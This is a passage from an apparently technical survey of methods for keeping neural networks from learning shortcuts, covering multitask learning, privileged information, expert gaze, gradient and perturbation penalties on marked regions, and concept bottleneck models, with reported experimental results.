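In multitask learning, one network predicts several targets. Its early layers compute a shared representation φ(x), and a separate output layer hₜ turns this into a prediction for each task t. Training minimises a weighted sum of the tasks' losses:

Σₜ wₜ × loss(hₜ(φ(x)), yₜ).

Every task's loss changes the weights inside φ, so a second target can affect which features the network keeps. Suppose φ has room for only one feature of a bird photograph, and that shape and background each predict the type of bird correctly 90 per cent of the time. The main label alone favours neither. If the second target is beak type, which shape predicts correctly 90 per cent of the time and background 75 per cent, then using shape gives 20 errors per 100 images across the two tasks and using background gives 35, so the summed loss favours shape. If the second target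 is the kind of scene, which background predicts perfectly and shape predicts correctly 82 per cent of the time, then using shape gives 28 errors and using background gives 10, so the network keeps the background.

Real networks can represent many features, so the main output layer may still use the wrong one. Developers can discard the extra output layers after training.

### Variables that work better as outputs

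*Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors* (Caruana and de Sa, 1996) showed that some variables help a model more as extra outputs than as inputs, even when they will be available in use. In the first experiment, a network learned F₁ = σ(A + B), where σ is the sigmoid function and A and B are random numbers between −5 and 5. The network received each number as a ten-digit binary code and had only 50 training examples. The extra variable was F₂ = σ(A − B), which is almost uncorrelated with F₁.

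Over 50 trials, the average error was 0.0648 without F₂, 0.0647 with F₂ as an input and 0.0631 with F₂ as an output (p = 0.013 for the last difference). To predict F₂, a network has to decode A and B from their binary codes, which it also has to do to predict F₁. As an input, F₂ provides only its own value, which helps little in predicting F₁.

The gain of 2.5 per cent is small, and the researchers designed the problem to produce it. Their second experiment shows more generally when extra variables are better used as outputs. The extra variables were copies of A and B with added noise. With little noise they worked best as inputs, because the network could skip the decoding. As the noise grew they became more useful as outputs, and at some noise levels using them as inputs was worse than leaving them out. Caruana and de Sa explain that a network with few examples comes to depend on the noisy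 inputs, so their noise passes into the prediction and the network learns less from the clean codes. When the same variables are outputs, the network tends to learn a smooth function through the noise.

An extreme case is a variable that is unavailable when the model is used. In the pneumonia project, hospitals would not have certain laboratory results at the time of the decision. Using the true results as extra outputs worked better than predicting them and using the poor predictions as inputs. Caruana and de Sa (2003), in *Benefitting from the Variables that Variable Selection Discards*, found the same effect when they took inputs that a selection procedure had rejected and used them as outputs. Performance was "somewhat better" at predicting pneumonia risk and at finding boundaries between sections of DNA.

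None of these experiments includes a distribution shift. The technique could easily do harm if the variable is a shortcut, because adding it as an output trains the network to represent it. If developers moved the time of day from the kidney model's inputs to its outputs, the network would probably become better at reconstructing it from the laboratory panels.

### Extra tasks and counterexamples

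Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, tested whether extra tasks reduce reliance on a known shortcut. Their first target task was MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The second sentence usually does follow when the two share most of their words, so a model can do well by measuring overlap. This fails on the HANS test set. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" contains every word of "The manager saw the tourists" but doesn't imply it. The second target task was to recognise paraphrases among pairs of Quora questions. The corresponding test set, PAWS, contains pairs with nearly the same words but different meanings.

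The researchers fine-tuned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained on ten times as much text. The extra tasks were other datasets of sentence pairs. All tasks shared the language model's representation, each dataset had its own linear output layer, and every loss had a weight of 1.

| Model | Shortcut test | Accuracy, target task only (%) | Accuracy, with extra tasks (%) |
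|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | HANS | 62.5 | 68.2 |
| RoBERTa | HANS | 74.1 | 72.8 |
| BERT | PAWS | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| RoBERTa | PAWS | 42.6 | 51.7 |

Accuracy on ordinary test data changed by no more than one percentage point. Extra tasks clearly helped on PAWS, though BERT still got more than half of the pairs wrong. On HANS, they helped BERT, while RoBERTa's small drop was within the variation between seeds.

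To find the cause, Tu and colleagues removed counterexamples from the training data. Of the about 364,000 pairs in the Quora data, 228 had exactly the same words but were not paraphrases. Removing them lowered the multitask BERT model's accuracy on PAWS from 45.9 to 38.2 per cent, which eliminated most of the gain. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3 per cent. Removing 727 similar counterexamples from the extra tasks had about the same effect as removing random examples from them. The extra tasks therefore helped BERT to learn from counterexamples already in the target data.

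Longer training also helped. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI alone and reached 53.8 per cent on HANS. Tu and colleagues made more passes through the same data and reached 62.5 per cent, a larger gain than the extra tasks then added. Ordinary accuracy stopped improving after about three passes, so a developer who used it to decide when to stop would have missed most of the improvement on HANS.

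### How a second task can introduce a shortcut

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, describe the opposite effect. Suppose a network learns to recognise both cows and scenes, and most cows in the training images stand in pastures. The scene task requires the shared representation to encode the background, which the output layer that detects cows can then easily use.

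If the two labels are correlated, the most accurate predictor on the training distribution also uses evidence for one label to predict the other. Suppose the visible animal makes "cow" 60 per cent likely, the background clearly shows a pasture, and cow and pasture labels agree in 90 per cent of images, with each label value equally common. The odds of a cow are then 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 to 1, a probability of 93 per cent. If the labels later agree in only 10 per cent of images, the correct odds are 1.5/9, a probability of 14 per cent, but the trained model still predicts 93 per cent. This is a structural conflict, like the surgical ink example. Hu and colleagues prove a version of this result for two binary labels with normally distributed features. They add that, with limited data, chance correlations can lead to the same error even when the labels are independent.

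They measured the effect on two artificial datasets in which the correlation between the tasks' labels changed after training. One, Multi-MNIST, shows two handwritten digits side by side, and each task is to read one digit. Their "spurious score" is the share of a model's sensitivity, measured by gradients, that falls on features irrelevant to the task.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy after the shift | Spurious score |
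|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-SEM (simulated variables) | One task | 0.906 | 0.128 |
| Multi-SEM (simulated variables) | Both tasks | 0.882 | 0.246 |
| Multi-MNIST | One task | 0.874 | 0.261 |
| Multi-MNIST | Both tasks | 0.846 | 0.328 |

Training accuracy was slightly higher with both tasks, so the loss after the shift did not come from difficulty in fitting the data.

The two studies are compatible. Tu and colleagues took their tasks from separate datasets, and each sentence pair had a label for only one task, so the labels could not be correlated within an example. In Hu and colleagues' data, every example had both labels. An expert who adds a second label to existing training examples creates data like Hu and colleagues', and has to consider whether the correlation between the two labels will last.

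Multitask training can still be the better choice when the training and test data differ. Hu and colleagues compared it with training each task separately on five such benchmarks, most of them with real data. Separate training was 2.7 per cent worse on average, with results ranging from 12.2 per cent worse on indoor scenes to 3.3 per cent better on Multi-MNIST. Their method divides the shared representation into uncorrelated modules and discourages each task from using modules whose usefulness differs between the training and validation data. It improved on ordinary multitask training by 5.5 per cent on average, but it needs a labelled validation set in which the correlation has changed.

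### Privileged information and distillation

Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, proposed a different use for information available only during training, which they called privileged information. Each training example is a triple (x, x*, y), where x is the ordinary input, x* is the privileged information and y is the label. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, gives a medical example in which x is a patient's current symptoms, x* is how the symptoms develop over the next three months, and y is the outcome of treatment after a year.

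Their algorithm, SVM+, extends the support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary and gives each training example a slack value that measures how badly the boundary fits it. SVM+ requires the slack to be a simple function of x*. If x* is an oncologist's report that calls a tissue sample ambiguous, the algorithm can treat a misfit on that sample as a hard case instead of bending the boundary to fit it. In theory, knowing the true slack values can make the bound on the error shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so 1,000 examples could give as tight a bound as a million would otherwise, ignoring constants.

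Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, extended the idea to other kinds of model through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. A "teacher" model first learns to predict y from x*. It then gives each training example a soft label s, such as a 60 per cent probability of cancer. Finally, a "student" model that receives only x minimises

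(1 − λ) × loss(y, student's prediction) + λ × loss(s, student's prediction),

where λ now runs from 0 to 1. If the recorded label is cancer, s is 0.6 and λ is 0.5, the loss pulls the student towards a prediction of 0.8.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested this on four artificial problems with 50 input features and 200 training examples. The last three columns show test accuracy in per cent.

| Privileged information | Teacher | Ordinary model | Student |
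|---|---|---|---|
| True distance from the class boundary, with noisy labels | 96 | 88 | 95 |
| Noise-free copies of the inputs | 90 | 68 | 70 |
| The three relevant features, the same for every example | 98 | 89 | 97 |
| Three relevant features that differ between examples | 96 | 55 | 56 |

An accurate teacher is not enough to help the student. In the second problem, the student can't undo the random noise in x. The fourth problem resembles having an expert draw a box around the relevant part of each image. The student there was a linear model, which can't represent a rule whose relevant features vary from example to example, so its failure is weak evidence about more flexible networks.

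There is also a limit to what distillation can do about shortcuts. For a teacher that sees both x and x*, probability theory gives

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, x*) p(x* | x), summed over the values of x*.

If the teacher has learned p(y | x, x*) exactly, a flexible student with unlimited data will learn the teacher's average prediction for each x, which is p(y | x). The student could have learned this from the labels alone. A shortcut in x that predicts y in training remains just as useful to the student. Soft labels also cannot separate two inputs that always agree, as in the two-weight example. Such a teacher can therefore help only if data are limited or if it makes training easier.

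### Where the reported gains come from

Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, argue that researchers have often credited privileged information with gains that have other causes. When they repeated the first artificial problem with more data, the student's accuracy stayed at 95 per cent, while the ordinary model's rose from 87 per cent with 200 examples to 94 with 1,000 and 95 with 2,000.

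They also repeated a test by Lopez-Paz and colleagues in which the teacher sees full images of handwritten digits and the student sees heavily shrunken ones. The original training stopped after 50 passes through the data, when the student was ahead. With longer training, the student's advantage disappeared. The original comparison also ignored the 50 passes needed to train the teacher.

A third test concerned TRAM, a network with shared early layers and two output branches. One branch receives the privileged information and trains the shared layers, while the other learns to predict without that information. In an artificial task, TRAM performed just as well when Provodin and colleagues replaced the privileged information with zeros. Its architecture must therefore explain why it learned faster than an ordinary network.

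They then compared the methods on four real datasets. The first two rows show AUC, rescaled so that chance is 0, and the others show accuracy. All values are percentages.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Distilled student | TRAM | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat purchases | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart disease | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
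| Smoking or drinking | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 73.1 |

The teacher performed best every time, so the privileged variables were informative, but neither method passed on a measurable benefit. This is strong evidence about small networks trained on large tables of data. It is weaker evidence about small medical datasets with detailed expert explanations, because at least three of the four datasets tested have tens of thousands of examples or more, and the privileged variables were ordinary columns such as clicks, age and income. Provodin and colleagues say they have not ruled out a benefit.

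Later theory by Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, helps explain the pattern. They distinguish the potential benefit of privileged information from the benefit realised. The potential benefit is the difference in risk between a predictor that never has x* and one that always has it, even in use. How much of that benefit is realised depends on how the developer turns the second predictor into one that works without x*, a step that can lose the whole advantage. On repeat purchases, the difference between the teacher and the ordinary model was about ten points, but the realised gain was zero. Bokov and colleagues also derive a measure that developers can compute from training data before fitting a model. In two families of statistical models, it tracked test gains as the quality of the privileged information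 varied.

Ding and Akoglu (2026), in *Toward Privileged Foundation Models*, report a more positive result. They train models for tabular data on artificial datasets, so they know exactly how each dataset was generated. In a test on detecting outliers, they supplied the means and variances used to generate the data and trained the network to reconstruct them from the visible examples. The network learned faster and reached a lower final loss than one without the extra information. But few experts can describe so completely how their data arose, and the test datasets came from the same generator as the training data.

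For language models, *PG-SFT* (2026) cites recent findings that teachers with privileged information can bias a student's solutions, suppress self-correction or produce unstable gains.

### Radiologists' gaze

Eye-tracking collects expert knowledge with little extra effort, because radiologists produce the data while they read scans. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, used it to direct a network towards possible disease. They divided each image into 196 patches and kept the 49 that the radiologist had looked at longest. They hid the other patches from most of the network and restored them at its last layer. This let the network use the wider context, but could also let it use shortcuts in the background.

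On mammograms, the same network's accuracy rose from 83.1 per cent without gaze to 92.8 per cent with it. The test set had about 83 images, so the difference is roughly eight more images classified correctly. A larger conventional network reached 92.1 per cent without gaze. On chest X-rays, accuracy rose from 81.2 to 85.6 per cent with gaze, but AUC hardly changed, at 74.5 without gaze and 74.1 with it.

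On the mammograms, keeping the 49 patches that the network itself had emphasised did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the radiologist's gaze added information. Keeping a single square block around the point of longest gaze lowered accuracy to 79.5 per cent, probably because it hid other places where the radiologist had looked.

The evidence about shortcuts is weaker. Ma and colleagues inspected heat maps of the regions that influenced each prediction and judged that the maps for 264 of the 410 mammograms had significantly improved. In 151 of these, they thought gaze had corrected the network's focus on a harmful region, such as the edge of the background. They did not test the network on images from another hospital or with an altered background, so the heat maps don't establish that its predictions depend less on the background. *Gaze-directed Vision GNN for Mitigating Shortcut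 Learning in Medical Image* (2024) objects that this method guides the network only during training, so the network may still use shortcuts on new images.

Radiologists also view the same image differently. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) compared the eye movements of five radiologists on each of 41 chest X-rays. Their gaze paths had an average correlation of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. All of them spent most time on the lungs and heart, so gaze data can direct a network away from the edges of an image. It is less useful for preventing a network from relying on a shortcut inside the chest, such as a medical device beside the diseased tissue, because radiologists may look at both.

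## Can experts mark the wrong reasons so that a model drops them?

Eye-tracking records where a radiologist looked, but it doesn't identify the parts of an image that shouldn't influence the diagnosis. In explanation supervision, experts mark which parts of each training input are relevant or irrelevant, and training penalises the model for using the irrelevant ones. For example, a dermatologist could outline the ink around a mole. The ink stays in the picture, and nobody has to mark new pictures after training.

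### The input-gradient penalty

To penalise a model for using a pixel, the training algorithm must measure the pixel's influence. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) used the input gradient, which gives the slope of the model's output with respect to each input feature. A pixel has a large slope if changing it slightly would change the output a lot.

The expert's marks form a table A, in which A_nd is 1 if feature d is irrelevant in example n and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

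Σₙ loss(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²,

where ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k for example n, and the θᵢ are the network's weights. The loss on the labels rewards correct answers. The λ₁ term squares the slopes of the log probabilities and adds them up over the marked features only. The λ₂ term is the usual penalty on large weights.

In the two-weight example, the prediction's slope with respect to x₂ is w₂ for every input, so penalising its square gives the soft constraint λw₂². A neural network's slopes vary from one input to the next, and experts can also mark different features as irrelevant for each input, since the same pixel can be irrelevant in one picture and important in another.

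Ross and colleagues shrink the slopes of irrelevant features rather than enlarge those of relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant slope should be. Even an important feature may have a slope near zero far from the boundary between two classes. They penalize the slopes of the marked features rather than delete the features because human marks can be imprecise.

As with other soft constraints, held-out accuracy is a poor guide for setting the penalty's strength, λ₁, when the held-out data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the label loss and the gradient penalty are about equally large, which requires no data in which the shortcut fails. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much stronger penalty outweighed the label loss and left the model guessing at random.

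### Tests with planted shortcuts

Decoy MNIST consists of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. In the training images, the square's shade is 255 − 25y for the digit y, so every 3 has a square of shade 180. In the test images, the shade is random. A small network reached 99.6 per cent accuracy in training but 55 per cent on the test, compared with 96 per cent on ordinary digits without squares. When Ross and colleagues marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

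The Iris-Cancer dataset joins measurements of two iris species to measurements of two classes of breast tumour, so that each species always appears with the same tumour class. A network trained on it averaged 92 per cent accuracy on the test set, but only 81 per cent when the four flower measurements were removed from that set. After training with those measurements marked as irrelevant, the network did almost equally well with and without them. An expert could have deleted the four columns instead. Marks on individual examples are more useful when the irrelevant part changes position from one example to the next, as the grey squares do.

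In a third dataset, of tiny coloured images, either of two rules was enough to tell the classes apart. In one class, the four corners shared a colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all differed. In the other class, neither was true. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule whatever the random seed. Marking the corners as irrelevant made it learn the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5 per cent of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included annotated examples. Over a wide range of intermediate settings, the network used both rules, so too few annotated examples or too weak a penalty may only reduce reliance on a shortcut.

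Experts who can't say in advance which features are irrelevant can choose between finished models. Ross and colleagues train a network, automatically mark the features its predictions are most sensitive to, and train another network that is penalised for using them. Repeating this produces a series of models that rely on different evidence. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored ordinary accuracy, but some reliance on the decoy squares returned in later repetitions.

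### Fewer labels, under the same distribution

Marks can also reduce the number of labels a model needs. The network in the two-rule task needed fewer than 100 examples to reach 95 per cent accuracy when everything except the corners was marked as irrelevant, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. Marking only the corners as irrelevant had the opposite effect when examples were scarce, probably because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

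Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, analyse the saving in terms of the candidate models that a constraint rules out. Leaving out some technical details, they prove that

error ≤ lowest error of any model that meets the constraint + 2 × complexity + sampling term.

Complexity, as in Makar and colleagues' analysis, measures how well the remaining candidates could fit noise. A constraint reduces complexity by removing candidates, but under structural conflict it also raises the lowest achievable error.

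For linear models, they consider an explanation that fixes the direction of the weights to within a small angle. With 1,000 features and an angle of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), their formula reduces the bound on complexity to about a tenth. The bound falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled examples, so the same bound could be reached with about a hundredth as many examples. An expert who only marks some features as irrelevant supplies much less information, so the reduction would be smaller.

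The analysis also covers how well a constraint that holds on the annotated examples will hold on new ones. It assumes the new examples come from the same distribution, so it gives no guarantee after a distribution shift.

### Why a zero slope is not enough

A slope describes only the effect of a very small change. Suppose x₂ records whether a photograph contains ink, as 0 or 1, and a network predicts

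f = 3x₂² − 2x₂³.

The output is 0 without ink and 1 with it, so the prediction depends entirely on ink. But the slope is 6x₂(1 − x₂), which is zero at both x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The gradient penalty is therefore zero for every training example, however large λ₁ is.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, prove a related result for Gaussian processes, a method of fitting smooth functions to data. A function can have zero slope along an irrelevant feature at every training point and still vary with that feature elsewhere, unless the developer allows only very smooth functions. But strong smoothing also flattens the response to relevant features. In a small neural network with two inputs, the boundary between classes ran straight past each training point but curved in between, and straightening it required a strong penalty on the weights.

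Their alternative is to change the marked region during training and require the correct label anyway:

loss(f(x), y) + α × the largest loss(f(x + mε), y) over the permitted changes ε,

where m is 1 for marked features and 0 for the rest. In the ink example, if changes of up to 1 are permitted, training also tests a photograph without ink at x₂ = 1, where the output is wrong.

Finding the worst change exactly is too hard for most networks, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. Random noise is simple but can miss harmful changes. A step-by-step search finds more harmful changes but takes more computation. Interval bounds give a range that must contain every possible output, but they scale poorly to large networks.

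Perturbation also becomes less effective as the number of irrelevant features grows, and an image background can contain thousands of irrelevant pixels. Suppose D irrelevant features all equal the label, and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise with variance 1/K. Heo and colleagues show that a linear model trained with random perturbations gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). If K is 10, the weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature and 0.10 with 90, because the model can average the 90 perturbed copies to cancel most of the added noise and recover the label.

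Heo and colleagues therefore also combined perturbations with the gradient penalty. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | Decoy MNIST (harder version) | Diseased leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Group DRO | 28.1 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
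| Interval bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

In this version of Decoy MNIST, the decoy fills half the image and can appear on either side. The gradient penalty alone made the network insensitive to the decoy, but also fairly insensitive to the digit. With interval bounds alone, the network still responded to the digit but also somewhat to the decoy, which helps explain why the combination did much better. The researchers tuned their methods on validation images in which the decoy no longer matched the digit, so a developer without such images might not do as well.

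In the skin lesion results, worst-group accuracy doesn't show that accuracy on cancers fell. About half of the harmless lesions in this dataset were photographed with a coloured patch, and none of the cancers were. Compared with ordinary training, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9 to 67.1 per cent, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6 to 63.2 per cent. Combining search with the gradient penalty gave 69.6 per cent on harmless lesions without a patch and 70.4 per cent on cancers. The combination still missed more cancers than ordinary training did, which a clinic might consider worse than the original reliance on patches.

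Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it to the steepest slope they can find near each training example. In the ink example, the slope reaches 1.5 halfway between the two values, so a search reaching that far would find it. Worst-group accuracy on the skin lesions was 63.0 per cent with the original penalty, 70.9 per cent when interval bounds were added, and 78.2 per cent with the best of their three versions. That version, which samples nearby points at random, was much less reliable on the leaves, averaging 66.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 29 points. A version that uses interval bounds reached 82.3 per cent there and varied by only about one point.

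The method also worked on text. When Ghitu and colleagues planted a shortcut in film reviews, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 0.1 per cent with ordinary training, 64.7 per cent with the original penalty and 83.0 per cent with their search-based version. They report that marking a fifth of the training examples can be enough, and that the quality of the marks matters more than their number.

### Do better saliency maps mean a better model?

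Ma and colleagues judged the effect of radiologists' gaze using saliency maps, which are heat maps of influential regions. When a map shifts onto the relevant region, researchers often treat this as evidence that the model has dropped a shortcut. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

They compared ordinary training with five methods that use an expert's mask of the relevant region. The input-gradient penalty and GradMask both penalise slopes outside the mask, with GradMask using the slope of the difference between the two classes' outputs. Two other methods compare the full image with a copy whose pixels outside the mask have been shuffled. ActDiff penalises any difference between the network's representations of the two images, while the adversarial method trains a second network to tell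 the representations apart and trains the first to prevent this. The fifth method, a control, trains the network only on the shuffled copies and tests it on full images.

In a synthetic task, networks had to classify images as containing one cross or two. A small box appeared in the bottom left corner with one cross and in the bottom right corner with two, and the test images reversed these positions. A network with ordinary training relied entirely on the box and scored an AUROC of 0. ActDiff, the adversarial method and the control all learned the intended task. The two slope penalties stopped the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best performance.

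The control generalised well, but its saliency maps still highlighted the box. Shuffling had hidden the box during training, so the network couldn't have learned what the box's position meant. Features that detect crosses probably also respond to the edges of a box, and this response would appear on a saliency map even if it favoured neither answer.

Viviano and colleagues then built two tasks from chest X-rays. In the first, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections. In training, 90 per cent of the patients with the condition came from one collection, and in the test 90 per cent came from the other. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the collections visibly differed. In the second task, networks had to detect pneumonia. The nuisance factor was the direction of the X-ray beam, and its link to the disease was reversed in the same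 way between training and test. The masks for this task were boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of disease.

The table gives test AUROC and the overlap between saliency maps and masks. Overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Training method | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
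| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies only (control) | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the heart task, the control had the highest AUROC, though its maps did not improve. On pneumonia, GradMask had the best maps but performed no better than chance, while ActDiff had the best AUROC but slightly worse maps than ordinary training. Across all training runs, models with better maps tended to generalise better in the synthetic task but not in the X-ray tasks.

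None of the methods fully removed the effect of the shortcut. When the training data lacked the correlation behind the shortcut, ordinary training scored 0.93 on the heart task and 0.76 on pneumonia. Using the masks on those data rarely helped and sometimes lowered scores sharply, as when ActDiff reduced the heart score to 0.63.

The input-gradient penalty did especially badly, possibly in part because of its settings. Viviano and colleagues tried strengths only up to 10, whereas Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, although the two scales aren't directly comparable. The formula also has a weakness when there are two classes. If p is the predicted probability of one class, the slope of the summed log probabilities equals the slope of the log odds multiplied by 1 − 2p, a factor that GradMask doesn't have. The input-gradient penalty therefore disappears when p is 0.5, however sensitive the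 log odds are to an irrelevant pixel.

A more general explanation for the weak link is that the confounder may not be confined to one part of the image. When a hospital's equipment affects every pixel, marking the background has the same limit as blanking it out, because the equipment's effect remains in the rest of the image. Penalizing the model's sensitivity to a concept's direction inside the network doesn't depend on location in the same way, and neither does distillation with counterfactual images.

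Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small datasets and large shifts, so maps may be more informative in other settings. Their validation data had the same reversed correlation as the test data, which should have made every method easier to tune, but a better map still did not reliably indicate a better model.

### Larger vision models

Recent work applies the same idea to large pretrained models and often generates the masks automatically. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) use a language model to list visible features of each class, such as a bird's beak and wings, and a segmentation model to find them in the training images. They then fine-tune a classifier so that its relevance map covers these features and avoids the rest of the image. The fine-tuning uses only 1,500 images, three for each of 500 classes.

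They tested their method on four pretrained models, with the input-gradient penalty and GradMask as baselines. For ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, accuracy on images with rotated objects was 40.3 per cent before fine-tuning, 42.2 per cent with GradMask, 44.8 per cent with the input-gradient penalty and 52.2 per cent with their method. The two older penalties were designed for full training, so they may work better there than in a short fine-tuning run.

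Most of the improvement doesn't require named features. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because standard models misclassify them, ViT-B's accuracy rose from 16.1 to 24.1 per cent with masks of the whole object and to 26.1 per cent with masks of its features. The advantage of feature masks is uncertain, because the paper's results for them on this test range from 24.1 to 27.8 per cent.

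In another comparison, removing the penalty on irrelevant regions from the training loss lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.1 to 19.1 per cent, while removing the reward for using relevant regions left it unchanged. So most of the gain on this test came from marking what to ignore. But these test sets vary pose, viewpoint and other properties as well as background, so they don't show how much reliance on any particular shortcut fell.

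Other recent results are mixed. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trained a network to produce the masks itself. Its classifier, trained on one collection of photographs, reached 96.6 per cent on another, compared with 91.9 per cent for the strongest alternative. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) used human annotations to supervise the difference between the saliency maps for two classes. This raised AUROC for detecting synthetic faces from 0.602 with earlier saliency-guided training to 0.651, but it didn't help on the other generalisation tasks or on ordinary test data.

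Developers of models that answer questions about images similarly penalize a model when its attention or predicted boxes miss the relevant objects. *GridVQA-X* (2026) varies such a penalty to produce two models for testing explanation methods, one that uses the intended spatial evidence and one that uses planted shortcuts.

### Explanations in words

Experts would often find it easier to write down a reason than to mark pixels. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, studied whether a language model can use written explanations to choose the right feature. They gave RoBERTa sequences of numbers in which the label depended on which of two particular numbers appeared more often. Each sequence also contained a second pair that didn't affect the label, and a code that indicated which pair did. The explanations listed the numbers in each pair, and the model received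 explanations from related training examples as extra input.

Accuracy was above 99 per cent when the two pairs were unrelated in training and the explanations listed both, but only about 75 per cent when the pairs always agreed in training. Ignoring the code then caused no training errors, so nothing in training pushed the model to learn what the code meant. Its accuracy matched that of answering yes whenever either pair indicated yes.

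More surprisingly, accuracy was also about 75 per cent when the explanations listed only the pair that counted, even if the pairs were unrelated in training. Although such an explanation is clearer to a person, the model received it as two more numbers at the end of a sequence. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations can help a model choose between features only if it can already interpret the explanations or can learn to do so from the training data. They expected language models to get better at this through pretraining, so the result for RoBERTa may not hold for newer models.

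They also tested three real datasets with human explanations, one on whether a sentence follows from another and two on relations between people or things named in a text. Adding explanations changed accuracy by between −0.35 and 0.63 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. On one of the relation datasets, going from 5,000 to 10,000 labelled examples without any explanations raised accuracy by 1.28 points.

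## What happens when predictions must pass through named concepts or logical rules?

Marked pixels and written reasons influence training, but the finished network may still combine its evidence in any way. An expert who knows the steps of a good judgement can build them into the model. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from signs such as bone spurs and narrowed joint spaces, and birdwatchers identify species from wing colour and beak shape. A concept bottleneck model likewise first predicts human-named concepts from the input, then predicts the label from those concepts alone.

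### Training and correcting a concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues adapted this older idea to modern neural networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their model is f(g(x)), where g turns an input x into one score per concept and f turns the scores into a prediction. Training requires the true concepts c for each example as well as its label y.

In independent training, g learns to predict c from x, while f separately learns to predict y from the true concepts. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's mistakes. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

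loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ × loss(g(x), c).

A large λ keeps the scores close to the true concepts. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer need not correspond to any concept.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on two datasets. The first has 36,369 knee X-rays, for which radiologists had graded ten signs of disease. The second has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 attributes. They gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so the expert knowledge amounts to a 200-by-112 table. The arthritis grade runs from 0 to 3, and the first column of results gives the root mean squared error in grades.

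| Training | Knee X-rays, error | Birds, share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concepts as extra targets, no bottleneck | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the X-rays, probably because radiologists assign the arthritis grade from these same signs. With a quarter of the data, the sequential model did about as well as the ordinary network did with all of it. On the birds, the bottleneck raised the error rate by two to seven percentage points, so the 112 attributes seem to omit some useful information.

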